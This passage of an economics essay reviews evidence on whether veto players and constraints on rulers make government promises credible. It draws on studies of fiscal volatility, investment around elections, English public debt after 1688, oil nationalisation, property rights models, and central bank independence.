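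Revenue is closer to what the company cares about. Arroyo Marioli, Fatás and Vasishtha (2023), in *Fiscal Policy Volatility and Growth in Emerging Markets and Developing Economies*, included it in an update covering 184 countries from 1990 to 2021, along with government consumption, total spending before interest and the budget balance before interest. Institutions and policy rules explain more than half of the differences in volatility between countries, and more constrained governments again have steadier policy. The political variables come from Polity and the International Country Risk Guide, so the pattern does not depend on POLCON alone. But Fatás worked on both studies, and this one still compares countries without testing whether governments keep particular promises. A higher tax on one foreign plant would barely affect national revenue. Emergency spending in the pandemic would clearly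 add to measured volatility, because the paper deliberately counts any reaction to outside events beyond a country's usual response to GDP.

Their estimate of the effect on income is also fairly modest. Over 30 years, the extra fiscal volatility of developing and emerging economies accounts for 8 per cent of their income gap with advanced economies.

### Oil, copper and budget rules

Constrained countries also differ from unconstrained ones in what they export. When the price of oil or copper jumps, governments that depend on it collect more revenue and tend to spend more. Arroyo Marioli and Vasishtha (2025), in *Fiscal Policy Procyclicality and Volatility in Commodity-Exporting Emerging and Developing Economies*, found fiscal policy about 40 per cent more volatile in developing and emerging economies that export commodities than in those that do not. A government that depends on oil revenue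 may have both an erratic budget and a weak parliament, in which case the two would be correlated even if parliament had no influence on spending. The regressions behind Fatás and Mihov's 54 per cent figure do not control for commodity exports.

Fiscal volatility in developing and emerging economies has fallen by nearly half over three decades. Arroyo Marioli and Vasishtha link lower volatility to fiscal rules, flexible exchange rates and fewer restrictions on international finance. They calculate that if the average commodity exporter in this group matched advanced economies on all three, it would gain about one percentage point of per capita growth every four to five years. Fiscal rules are closer than extra veto players to what Kydland and Prescott recommended, but a country that adopts a fiscal rule may already have decided to run steadier fiscal policy.

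Budget institutions also seem to matter more than politics in Europe. Albuquerque (2010) followed 25 EU countries from 1980 to 2007 and found that better fiscal institutions substantially reduce the volatility of public spending. Political factors, apart from one index of party concentration, seemed to have no effect. This is hard to reconcile with Fatás and Mihov, who found a strong link between POLCON and steady spending among OECD members. Perhaps EU countries already had enough vetoes that further differences mattered little, while their budget procedures still varied a good deal.

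### Countries that change

Comparisons over time within a country can control for its geography, history and other fixed features, but they are of limited use with POLCON because the number of veto points in a country rarely changes. In *Volatility and Political Institutions*, Besley and Mueller approach this problem with a model in which constraints on the executive affect both the average quality of policy and how much it varies. They fit the model to growth data and find that the effect of adopting strong constraints would differ considerably between countries. Growth is less volatile under strong constraints, which they explain by steadier policy, though they do not observe policy directly.

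*The Path of Reform* measures volatility in countries' institutions rather than in their spending. Across 89 countries from 2000 to 2015, an increase of one standard deviation in this volatility lowers growth by about half a percentage point. The effect is largest in poor, liberalising countries with weak institutions, so even changes that economists would welcome can slow growth while they are under way. These findings support the idea that instability harms growth, but they do not show whether vetoes prevent instability.

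Elections regularly raise the prospect of a new government with new policies, so researchers can use them to study the effects of constraints without waiting for a constitution to change. Canes-Wrone, Ponce de Leon and Thieme (2023) found in *Electoral Cycles, Investment, and Institutional Constraints in Developing Democracies* that this prospect disturbs investment less where the executive is more constrained. The pattern is stronger in countries with presidents and fixed election dates than in parliamentary systems.

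## Does private investment rise when policy is harder to change?

Steadier policy helps the company in the plant example only if it then builds the plant. Researchers have tested whether stable policy increases investment by studying telephone networks, Dutch investment abroad and how companies behave around elections. Most found that investment is higher, or falls less, where policy is harder to change. But the most convincing studies measure what happens within a year or so of an election, so they provide little evidence about how much a country invests in the long run.

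### Why companies wait

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a factory built today is worth $1,100 on average, a profit of $300. By the rule business schools usually teach, the company should build it.

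But the company could also wait a year and build only if the price goes up. In today's money, that plan is worth

0.5 × (1,500 − 800/1.1) = $386.

Waiting is better because the company never ends up with a factory it regrets. This argument holds only if the company cannot get its money back after building and can still build next year. By waiting, the company loses the first year's revenue. If the factory cost less than $642, that loss would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the company should build at once. Pindyck concludes that a government trying to stimulate investment may achieve more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives.

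The company in the plant example had to spend its money before it learned what the tax would be. Suppose instead that it can wait for an election next year that will settle the tax. If the probability of the higher tax is 0.6, building now loses 10 on average. Waiting, and building only if the low tax survives, gains 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average, minus whatever the company loses through the delay. With the second body's veto, the probability falls to 0.3, so building now gains 20 and waiting gains 35, again before any loss from the delay. The veto halves the advantage of waiting, from 30 to 15, and makes building now profitable on average, but the company will still wait unless a year's delay costs it more than 15.

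Waiting helps a company only if time will resolve its doubts. In the pure commitment problem, the government is tempted to raise the tax only once the plant exists, so the company learns nothing by waiting and may never build. Vetoes could therefore bring investment forward, increase total investment, or both, and evidence of one effect is not necessarily evidence of the other.

Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, calculated what doubt costs when a government is equally likely to reverse a reform in any year. The reform in this model lowers a tax to attract capital into some activity. Investors will move their capital only if

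t ≤ (r − r*) − ρε − π(ε + θ)

where t is the new tax, measured in points of annual return, r the return before tax, r* the return elsewhere, ρ the investor's discount rate, ε the cost of moving in, θ the cost of getting out again and π the probability of reversal. The last term works like an additional tax. If moving in and out costs three quarters of the price of the capital, a 10 per cent chance of reversal discourages investment as much as a tax of 7.5 percentage points a year. Rodrik notes that this is two to three times a reasonable real interest rate.

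A good reform can therefore reduce the incentive to invest. With the same moving costs, a reform that adds 10 percentage points to the annual return will do so if investors think the chance of collapse is above 13.3 per cent. Rodrik adds that these doubts can be self-fulfilling, because a reform that attracts no investment is harder to sustain. A veto that protects a reform after it passes could break this cycle, but it would also have made the reform harder to pass.

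The size of these effects in practice is less clear. Pindyck and Solimano (1993), in *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment*, used data from developing and industrialised countries and found that uncertainty about the profitability of capital affects investment as the theory predicts, but only moderately. The effect was greatest in developing countries. This uncertainty had little correlation with the usual indicators of political instability. Of the economic indicators they tried, only inflation was closely related to it.

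Some spending increases when policy is uncertain. Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2015) found in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty* that American companies raise their research and development spending by an average of 4.6 per cent in years when their states elect governors. This is compatible with Pindyck's theory. A company that builds a factory gives up the option to wait, whereas research gives it the option to invest later, and options are worth more when the future is uncertain. The argument for vetoes therefore applies best to expensive assets that a company cannot move or resell.

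### Telephones, power stations and growth

Infrastructure is the clearest example of such assets. It takes decades to pay for itself, it can't be moved, and voters care about its prices. *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment* (Henisz 2002) tracked telephones and electricity generating capacity per person in up to 129 countries over as many as 119 years. It measured political constraints with the version of POLCON that covers only the executive and the legislature.

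In the 1999 draft of the article, a one-standard-deviation rise in POLCON (0.25) is associated with annual growth that is 0.2 percentage points faster for telephones and 0.4 points faster for generating capacity. After fifty years, a country with the higher score would have about 10 per cent more telephones and just over 20 per cent more capacity. Henisz calls the effect moderate. In another version of the telephone regression, the coefficient is half as large and marginally statistically significant.

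Henisz controlled for income, the size of the existing network and all the fixed characteristics of each country, so the result does not come simply from lasting differences between countries such as Switzerland and Chad. But countries that gain an effective parliament often change in other ways at the same time, and Henisz could not control for most of these changes over such a long period. The data also cover public utilities, so they are not strictly evidence about private investment. Henisz argues that managers of public utilities also respond to political institutions, but they don't face the loss that worries a private investor.

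The same study examines when each country first invested in the two technologies. Ten years after the first country adopted the telephone, an independent African country with average constraints had a 0.8 per cent chance of adopting it in a given year, compared with 2.7 per cent if its constraints were one standard deviation higher. For electricity, the figures were 5.0 and 9.7 per cent.

These results deserve much less weight than the ones on growth. Henisz had too little economic data to control for income, and many of the adoption dates cannot be right, such as 1947 for the first telephones in West Germany, 1964 in Russia and 1972 in Bangladesh. These dates seem to mark when the state was founded or when its statistics began. Since new states often had weak parliaments, this error alone could produce a link between low constraints and late adoption.

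Henisz's earlier study of economic growth found larger effects. In that study, a rise of one standard deviation in POLCON goes with 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points more growth per year, depending on the statistical method. Over 30 years, the lower figure would make a country about 16 per cent richer and the higher one about 31 per cent. An equivalent improvement in the International Country Risk Guide's rating goes with 1.3 points more growth per year, but Henisz points out that this rating is subjective and dates from the end of the period, when the raters could already see which countries had done well.

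The growth study's version of POLCON has a similar problem. Henisz identified independent courts partly from a law-and-order rating for 1985–90, and applied that rating to the whole period since 1960. A country that grew rich and orderly by 1985 could therefore get a higher score for 1965. Growth also reflects many things besides investment. The association of 0.5 to 0.9 points fits the theory but doesn't prove that vetoes caused companies to build more.

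### Countries that gain strong constraints

Besley and Mueller (2017), in *Institutions, Volatility and Investment*, come closer to isolating the effect on investment. They used Dutch central bank figures, broken down by sector, on what multinationals in the Netherlands invested in 156 countries between 1983 and 2012. They counted a country as having strong constraints if it scored the maximum of 7 on Polity's scale of executive constraints. Over the period, 33 countries moved into or out of that category, including Poland, Argentina, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey.

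When a country adopts strong constraints, Dutch investment in it more than doubles. The coefficient is 0.787 for whole countries and 0.902 for sectors within countries. Besley and Mueller describe these as increases of about 82 and 90 per cent, but in this kind of regression they correspond to increases of 120 and 146 per cent. The estimate for whole countries is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 20 per cent more investment to almost four times as much. The effect is smaller in the UN trade agency's figures on investment from all countries, where the coefficient is 0.392, an increase of about 48 per cent.

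Several findings support the view that constraints cause investment to rise. Investment jumped about a year after the constraints arrived and had not started rising before then. The estimates compare each country with its own past, and they barely change when Besley and Mueller control for EU membership, trade and financial reforms, or political unrest. Other features of democracy, such as competitive selection of the country's leader, made no significant difference. Investment rose almost twice as much in sectors prone to bribery as in others, as one would expect if constraints protect companies from politicians.

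Growth was steadier under strong constraints than under weak ones, but constraints do not seem to make countries grow faster. Between 1970 and 2010, growth per person typically differed from its average by about 4 percentage points under strong constraints and by about 8 under weak ones. Average growth was 2.2 per cent a year under strong constraints and 1.9 per cent under weak ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. The countries that spent at least five years in each category show the same pattern.

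Besley and Mueller explain this with a model in which a legislature can replace the executive's policy with a middling default. Suppose that good policy produces growth of 4 per cent, bad policy produces none and the default produces 2, and that the executive chooses well half the time. Without the legislature, growth is either 4 or 0 and averages 2. If the legislature imposes the default half the time, whether the executive's policy is good or bad, growth averages 3 in the good case and 1 in the bad. The overall average is still 2, but the gap has halved. Average growth would rise if the legislature blocked mostly bad policies and fall if it blocked mostly good ones. In the model, companies must install capital before they know how productive it will be, so they invest more when growth is less volatile.

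The model fits the data best when it assumes that investors rely heavily on the experience of other countries with similar institutions. In the country-level version, that experience carries as much weight as 46 years of a country's own record. This would explain why investment jumped so soon after the change, before the new institutions had a track record.

The findings are harder to apply to a single additional veto. Investment responded to the step from 6 to 7 on Polity's scale but showed no consistent pattern at lower levels, so a new check on a government that remains dominant may achieve little. A higher score also may not reflect a new institution. Polity's coders raised Argentina from 6 to 7 in 2015, after an opposition candidate won the presidency and faced a congress controlled by his opponents. Investors might respond to the new president's policies as much as to the congress.

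More than half of the Dutch flows come from special purpose entities, which companies create for narrow aims such as isolating financial risk, so some of the recorded investment may never have been used to build anything. A multinational that chooses Poland may also be turning down another country, so part of the investment a country gains from stronger constraints may be lost by its competitors.

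### What happens around elections

Canes-Wrone and colleagues compared how elections disturb investment under weaker and stronger constraints, using data on private fixed investment, such as construction, in 57 developing democracies from 1975 to 2017. On average, investment growth was about 3.3 percentage points lower in the year around an election than at other times. Their coding of the election period mostly captures the months before the vote, when companies do not yet know who will govern.

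The size of the drop depends heavily on POLCON. With controls for country and year, the estimated change in investment growth is

−12.7 + 22.1 × POLCON

percentage points. A country with a score of zero would lose 12.7 points, one with a score of 0.3 would lose about 6, and the drop disappears at a score of about 0.58. The pattern is similar with Polity's scale and with another index of limits on government, though one of the four versions they tried falls short of conventional significance. The fixed election dates behind most of this effect let companies know well in advance when to hold back.

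Outside election periods, investment did not grow significantly faster in more constrained countries. The benefit in this study is therefore a smaller interruption to investment around elections. Companies may make up some of the lost investment after the vote, and if they make up all of it, the country gets the same plants slightly later.

Fixed election dates make it easier to believe that elections cause the drop in investment, because governments cannot time the vote to suit the economy. They do not establish that constraints make the drop smaller, because constrained countries differ from others in many ways. Canes-Wrone and colleagues tried to address this by predicting constraints in former colonies from population density in 1500 and from whether the country inherited British common law or continental civil law. The result holds, with a larger but much less precise estimate. However,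 the method assumes that legal tradition affects how investment responds to elections only through constraints. That is a lot to assume, since commercial law also affects how safely people can lend and sign contracts.

American states offer a cleaner comparison because they share a currency, a federal government and much of their law. In some states one party controls both the governorship and the legislature (unified government), while in others the parties share control (divided government). *The Real Effects of Checks and Balances* (Duquerroy, 2019) examines 358 elections for governor between 1978 and 2010. When a state switched from divided to unified government, companies headquartered there reduced their investment rate by about 3 per cent over the following year, relative to companies in states that did not switch.

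Duquerroy then looked only at states with divided government where a very close race decided whether the government became unified. Since luck largely decides such races, the states that became unified should otherwise be similar to those that stayed divided. Investment fell by 4.5 per cent in the states that became unified. This comparison is the best evidence of a causal effect among the studies here, although it rests on only 33 to 53 elections.

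The effect lasts for one year, which suggests that companies wait to see what the new government will do before going ahead. It is about twice as large for smaller companies, which tend to be more exposed to a single state's policies. Job creation also falls, by 1.7 per cent, but fewer jobs disappear, so total employment growth hardly changes. An economist reported in Quartz that policy uncertainty reduced American business investment much less when the parties shared control of Congress.

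Even so, these companies may have been waiting for good news rather than fearing broken promises. Duquerroy mentions the period after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, when a corporate tax cut was likely but there were two rival plans and no clear timetable. A company would have had good reason to postpone a project until it knew which plan would pass. A veto that made the tax cut impossible would have removed the uncertainty, but few investors would have welcomed it.

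Duquerroy also found no clear increase in company investment when states moved from unified to divided government, and a significant fall in the states where the parties were furthest apart. If vetoes encourage investment, companies should have invested more after the change.

*Policy Uncertainty and Manufacturing Investment*, another study of elections for governor, suggests instead that companies move investment to other states rather than merely delay it. It uses term limits as a source of uncertainty, because they prevent the incumbent from standing again. In election years, manufacturers invest less when the race is closer. A 10 per cent larger margin of victory is associated with about 0.27 per cent more investment. The lost investment does not return the following year, but investment in neighbouring states rises. The state therefore loses more than it would from a delay, but the loss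 to the country is smaller than the figures for a single state suggest.

### American tariffs since 2025

The United States scores well on every measure of constraint, yet its tariff policy in 2025 depended largely on President Trump. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives presidents economic powers in a national emergency, to impose tariffs on most of the world and change them without a vote in Congress. He announced separate rates for dozens of countries on 2 April and suspended most of them for 90 days a week later. New tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent in April and fell to 30 per cent in May.

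A general score does not capture this because Congress had delegated the power in advance. Once a president declares an emergency and sets a tariff, Congress has to pass a new measure to remove it, and that measure faces the same veto points that normally make it hard to introduce a tax. The president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. In 2025 the Senate voted to end some of the emergencies, but House leaders put off votes in the House, and the tariffs stayed.

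The courts were a more effective check, but they were slow. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but they stayed in force during the appeals. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. The president promptly announced a new global tariff under the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days unless Congress extends them. This resembles the seesaw effect that Acemoglu and colleagues described in Ghana, in which a ruler who loses one policy instrument turns to another.

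One stated aim of the tariffs was to bring factories to the United States, but uncertainty also discourages that investment. Suppose a tariff adds 5 percentage points to the annual return on an American factory. With Rodrik's moving costs, a 7 per cent chance each year that the tariff will disappear is enough to cancel the incentive to build, so even a company that would gain from the tariff has reason to hesitate.

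The effect of this uncertainty on investment is hard to measure because tariffs also make imported machinery and parts more expensive, which could reduce investment even if everyone expected the rates to last for ever. Many researchers measure policy uncertainty by counting how often newspapers or other texts mention it, but Akey, Julio and Liu found that the link between such measures and company investment comes entirely from the part of the measures that earlier economic conditions explain. An estimate based on a text index could therefore attribute to uncertainty a fall in investment that a weak economy or the tariffs themselves caused.

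## Are property and public debt safer where rulers can be vetoed?

Lending to a government is much like building the plant, because the lender hands over the money first and finds out later whether the government will repay it. Governments can also seize land, cancel licences, or create inflation and repay their debts in money that buys less. The modern debate about whether vetoes prevent this began with an article on seventeenth-century England and has spread to oil wells, foreign debt and central banks. The answers depend partly on how researchers measure safety. Some count events, such as defaults and seizures. Others use prices, such as interest rates, or the opinions of experts, who may rate a country highly simply because it is rich.

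### Lending to the English Crown

The Stuart kings of England rarely had enough money. In 1617 James I had revenue of £450,000 and spent £486,000. The Crown covered such gaps by demanding loans and by selling land, which reduced its later income. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a loan of about £100,000 that James took in 1617, at 10 per cent for one year. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, lowered the rate to 8 per cent in 1624, and repaid the principal in 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on a further debt of more than a million pounds.

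A king who cheats lenders will find it harder to borrow again, which ought to discourage cheating. But this threat is weakest in wartime, when the king may not survive to need another loan. Suppose defaulting saves him 100 and good credit is worth 10 a year from next year. If he values each year at 95 per cent of the one before, good credit is worth 190 to him and he repays. If a war threatens his throne and he values each year at only 80 per cent of the one before, good credit is worth 40 and he defaults.

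In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Wealthy people could block a default through their representatives in Parliament. Parliament also set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans. The Bank would have had to stop payments if the government had not paid it interest, so a default would have cut off the government's next loan.

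North and Weingast also explain why Parliament did not start taking people's wealth itself. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and the courts were independent of both. Parliament also voted the king enough tax revenue to reduce his need to take people's wealth.

The government was soon borrowing on a new scale:

| Period | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
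|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, small short-term loans only |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million | 8–14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

In the nine years to 1697, public debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent. Heavier borrowing would normally push interest rates up, yet they fell. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as much less risky.

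The size of the change is easier to see if the interest rates are converted into chances of default. The Dutch were borrowing long term at 4 per cent on the eve of the Revolution. If a lender could have earned that rate safely, a rate of 14 per cent would compensate for a 9 per cent chance each year of losing everything, and a rate of 8 per cent for a chance of just under 4 per cent.

But all the long-term rates in the table date from after the Revolution. The famous fall from 14 to 3 per cent therefore happened under the new regime, over about forty years, and is weak evidence of how the change from the old regime affected rates. The constitution cannot explain all the differences between loans either. In March 1694 Parliament approved one loan at 14 per cent and another, which launched the Bank of England, at 8 per cent.

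### How quickly did borrowing become cheaper?

*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) also judges safety by interest rates. It finds that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, so some of the later fall probably came from cheaper credit in both countries. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. *Institutions, deficits, and wars*, also by Sussman and Yafeh, covers government borrowing from the 1690s to the 1990s and similarly finds that wars and instability clearly affect what governments pay to borrow, while institutional reform typically has little effect in the short run.

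This is strong evidence against a sudden fall in the price of credit, but weaker evidence against a rise in trust, because the government was borrowing so much more. If lenders charge the same rate on £17 million as they did on £1 million, they have become more willing to lend. Two changes could explain this. Parliament's veto made the government less free to default, and Parliament's new taxes gave it more money to repay with. Both came at about the same time, so we can't tell from the English figures how much each contributed.

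Giving lenders control over a borrower makes it more willing to repay, but doesn't help it repay if it has run out of money. The Corporation of London, the city's government, was an oligarchy of wealthy merchants, and it borrowed at lower interest rates than the king. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman 2022) uses the Corporation's account books to show that interest rates in London fell by about 3.5 percentage points during the century. They had briefly reached 4 per cent by 1680, close to the rate in Amsterdam, but after the Revolution the two cities' rates moved apart again until the 1730s. Despite the merchants' good reputation, the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debts in 1683, probably because rebuilding after the Great Fire had cost more than it could afford.

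Wells and Wills (2000) found that stock prices after 1688 reacted when the return of the Stuarts seemed more likely. Investors evidently thought they had something to lose if the new regime fell, although the price reactions do not show which part of the regime they valued.

A veto for the wealthy also doesn't seem to be the only thing that reassures lenders. In the nineteenth century, Britain gave the vote to many people with little property. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that the extra interest investors demanded on British debt dropped sharply as these reforms moved forward and passed. The reforms could have alarmed bondholders, but Dasgupta and Ziblatt suggest that investors saw wider voting rights as a way to keep the country stable.

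### Land, roads and rivers

North and Weingast treat the growth of public debt as a sign that all private property had become safer. If so, the price of land and other private assets should have risen relative to the income they earned, and returns should have fallen. A field that earns rent of 5 a year and sells for 100 returns 5 per cent. If buyers fear that the king will take it and offer only 80, the return rises to 6.25 per cent.

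Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, compared private returns before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, and in quiet and turbulent periods, and found that the Revolution had little effect on them. According to Murrell's (2017) summary in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, Clark concluded that political events hardly affected the private economy at any time in the seventeenth century. On this view, most landowners did not face the insecurity of property that the Revolution supposedly ended.

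Murrell makes a broader case against treating 1688 as a turning point. He examined each clause of the Bill of Rights of 1689 and the Act of Settlement of 1701, and found that most of the clauses that lasted confirmed existing practice and that most of the truly new ones did not last. He then looked for sudden changes in fifty social and economic data sets from the period. These changes began before 1688 and continued afterwards, and the year itself did not stand out. This is good evidence that the Revolution did not transform all of English society at once, though it could still have mattered a great deal in a few activities where the Crown had been a particular threat.

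Rights to improve roads and rivers probably became safer after the Glorious Revolution. People needed these legal rights before they could make improvements, and in the 1600s several lost them through political upheavals or decrees from the king. In *Did the Glorious Revolution Contribute to the Transport Revolution?*, Bogart (2010) found that investment in roads and rivers rose substantially in the mid-1690s, after controlling for other influences, and he describes the increase as permanent. The risk of losing improvement rights, measured by how often people lost them, also fell.

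Bogart and Clark can both be right. Centuries of common law protected landowners, but a right to improve a river was a recent favour from the government, and the investor could not recover the money once it was spent on the river. The investor was therefore in much the same position as the company with the plant.

An almost opposite explanation for the new roads and rivers is that the Revolution made projects harder to block. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* describes 1688 as the moment when England swept away a "vetocracy" that had held back growth for centuries. Some recent historians similarly argue, according to Sussman, that the Revolution mattered because it enabled Parliament to transfer rights over land, not because it made those rights more secure. A Parliament with that power can overrule a landowner who doesn't want a canal. Investors in a river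 would have welcomed both the new power and more secure rights, since they want permission to be easy to get and hard to take away. Bogart's evidence on lost rights supports the idea that vetoes protected investors, but some of the extra investment may have come from Parliament's greater ability to approve projects.

Safer investments did not make the whole economy grow faster, at least not soon. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) cite estimates that English income per person grew by 0.69 per cent a year from the 1650s to the 1690s, but by only 0.27 per cent a year from the 1690s to the 1760s. They also point out that the British Parliament protected the property of slave owners, so whether a veto over changes to property does any good depends on whose interests the veto player represents.

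### Oil wells, insurance and defaults

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied oil nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to take over oil companies when the price of oil was high and political institutions were weak. The theory predicts this, because a high price makes reneging more profitable and weak institutions make it easier.

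Counting seizures can understate the risk to property. A government that nobody trusts may have little to seize. A government can also take most of a company's profits through taxes or new regulations without nationalising anything.

Insurance prices partly avoid these problems, since an insurer has to judge what might happen to an investment as well as what has already happened. Jensen (2008), in *Political Risk, Democratic Institutions, and Foreign Direct Investment*, used the prices multinationals pay for insurance against political risks, including expropriation. Insurance was cheaper in democracies, mainly because their executives were more constrained. Insurers have reason to be careful because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they may still rely on the same impressions of a country as everyone else.

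The evidence on default gives less support to judging safety by the number of vetoes alone. Presidential democracies divide power between a president and a separately elected congress, yet between 1976 and 2000 they were 4.9 times as likely as parliamentary ones to default on their foreign debts, according to Kohlscheen (2007), in *Why Are There Serial Defaulters?* Kohlscheen's explanation resembles the one Fatás and Mihov gave for erratic spending under presidents: a parliament can dismiss ministers who default, but a congress cannot dismiss a president for doing so. Many of the presidential democracies are in Latin America, which has a long history of debt crises, but the difference remains when Kohlscheen compares countries with similar locations, colonial origins and economies.

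*Political Institutions and Debt Crises* (Van Rijckeghem and Weder, 2009), which also counts defaults, is more favourable to vetoes. It finds that either a parliamentary system or sufficient checks and balances almost rules out default on foreign debt in a democracy, but only if the economy is strong enough or the government has enough ready money. As in London in 1683, political institutions protect lenders most when the borrower can afford to repay.

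### What do expert scores measure?

Evidence on the rule of law relies more on expert opinion. In *Veto Players and the Rule of Law in Emerging Democracies*, Andrews and Montinola (2004) found that new democracies with more veto players had a stronger rule of law, as measured by expert ratings. Many studies of growth use similar ratings of how likely a government is to expropriate investors.

Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) object to these ratings in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* Experts give a good score to a government they see leaving investors alone, whether it had to or merely chose to. A dictator who chooses to respect property can therefore score as well as a prime minister whom parliament and the courts would stop from seizing it. Scores also tend to improve as countries grow richer, so where good scores and prosperity go together, prosperity may be the cause.

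Glaeser and colleagues make the same complaint about Polity's scale of executive constraints, although it is supposed to describe institutions. Haiti scored 1 under the Duvaliers, 7 after Jean-Bertrand Aristide won the presidency in 1990, 1 again after the coup of 1991, and 7 when he returned in 1994. Lasting constraints could hardly appear and disappear so fast. Glaeser and colleagues also found that written rules, such as judges' terms of office and courts' power to review laws, did little to predict growth, and that schooling predicted it better.

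This seriously weakens the evidence from expert ratings of the rule of law. It also weakens some studies that measure safety by events or prices, because they may still use an expert score to decide which countries are constrained. The objection largely doesn't apply to Kohlscheen's study, because defaults are events and a country's constitution shows whether it has a president or a parliamentary government.

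Vetoes may still be useful despite this objection, since written rules may predict little because some governments ignore them. But if that is the reason, researchers need a way to identify working vetoes without looking at how well the government has behaved.

### When another veto makes property less safe

An extra veto can harm the investor as well as fail to help, as *Endogenous Property Rights* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2013) shows. People without a veto sometimes protect each other because each fears being the next to lose property. Giving one of them a veto can remove that person's fear, and with it the reason to protect the others.

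In one of their examples, five people share 15 units of wealth. Call them A, B, C, D and E:

| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Any three of them can vote to redistribute the wealth, but E can veto any change. People vote for a proposal if they would neither gain nor lose from it. There is no final round, so the group can always redistribute the wealth again, and everybody thinks ahead.

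Suppose E proposes to take B's unit. C has nothing to lose and votes yes, so E needs only one more vote, from A or D. But if the proposal passes, B will have nothing either, and E can then use the votes of B and C to take everything from A and D. A and D foresee this, so they vote no and B keeps the unit. E cannot win A's vote by offering A a share, because E could take it back in the next round.

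If D also has a veto, nobody can take anything from D without D's consent, so D no longer has a reason to defend A and B. C, D and E have the three votes they need, including both vetoes. They can take all of A's and B's units, leaving D with 2 and E with 13.

The security of the wealth depends heavily on who gets the new veto. Under the paper's rule for two veto players, the wealth is secure if the three people without a veto all own the same amount. If C gets the veto instead of D, those three are A, B and D, with 1 each. C and E would need one of their votes to seize anything, and the alliance survives because whoever voted for a seizure would be the next to lose their wealth.

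Requiring a larger majority can have a similar effect. Suppose E is again the only person with a veto, but a change now needs four votes. Any two people can then block a change. A and B know they can protect each other from now on, so they no longer need D and can join C and E in voting to take D's unit. Diermeier and colleagues report that in their general model, adding a veto player or raising the required majority almost always leads to some redistribution.

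This example is consistent with Tsebelis's result that an extra veto player can never enlarge the set of possible changes, because that result takes each person's preferences over policies as given. Here the veto changes what D wants, since D opposed taking B's property only out of fear of what would follow.

The model has no production, so it cannot be used to estimate how much investment a country would lose. It also assumes that people look several steps ahead and vote with the proposer when they are indifferent. It shows that vetoes can backfire, but not how often they do. Still, the logic is plausible outside the model. If a treaty lets foreign companies take the government to an international tribunal, those companies have less reason to press for honest local courts, and domestic companies may lose a powerful ally.

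### Promises about inflation

Inflation takes wealth from lenders only when it is higher than they expected. Such a surprise can also raise output for a while, so even a government with no debts may be tempted to cause one. People who expect this demand higher wages and interest rates in advance, and the country then gets inflation without the extra output.

Many countries have handed control of interest rates to an independent central bank. But that independence rests on a law, which a later law can undo. Keefer and Stasavage therefore argue in *The Limits of Delegation* (2003) that an independent central bank adds more to credibility where several veto players would have to agree to overrule it.

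A central bank has more freedom when the politicians who could overrule it disagree more. Suppose the bank wants inflation of 2 per cent and the governing party wants 6. If the party can change the law alone, it will overrule the bank and get 6. If it needs the consent of a coalition partner that wants 3, the bank can set policy to produce 3 per cent and nobody can overturn it, because the partner will refuse anything higher and the governing party anything lower. If the partner wanted 2, the bank could safely aim for 2.

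Vetoes alone would not have the same effect. A jump in oil prices can push inflation from 2 to 6 per cent without a vote in parliament, and a party that prefers 6 per cent could then veto any response. Somebody must be able to act to keep a promise about inflation, and the veto helps by protecting the central bank's power to do so.

Keefer and Stasavage tested this by comparing inflation and the replacement of central bank governors across countries, so they measured credibility mainly by events. They found that where there were several veto players, central bank independence was more likely to work and governments were less likely to replace governors for political reasons. Both effects were stronger where the veto players were further apart politically. As with the other cross-country comparisons, countries with more veto players may have differed in other ways that also kept inflation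 low.

More recent evidence shows what happens when governments get round the legal protection by changing the governor. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper published in March, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They counted a change as non-political if it followed the normal rules and the press reported no political friction or favouritism. All three read the news coverage of the remaining cases to decide whether politics was the motive.

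After the announcement of a politically motivated change of central bank governor, short-term interest rates fell, and both actual and expected inflation rose. Economic growth also picked up, which helps explain why governments are tempted to make such changes. The effects were stronger when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to coordinate policy with the finance ministry. In those cases, forecasts of long-term inflation rose by 1 percentage point more over two years than in comparable countries, but they did not rise when the new governor was orthodox. Forecasts of long-term growth did not improve in either case.

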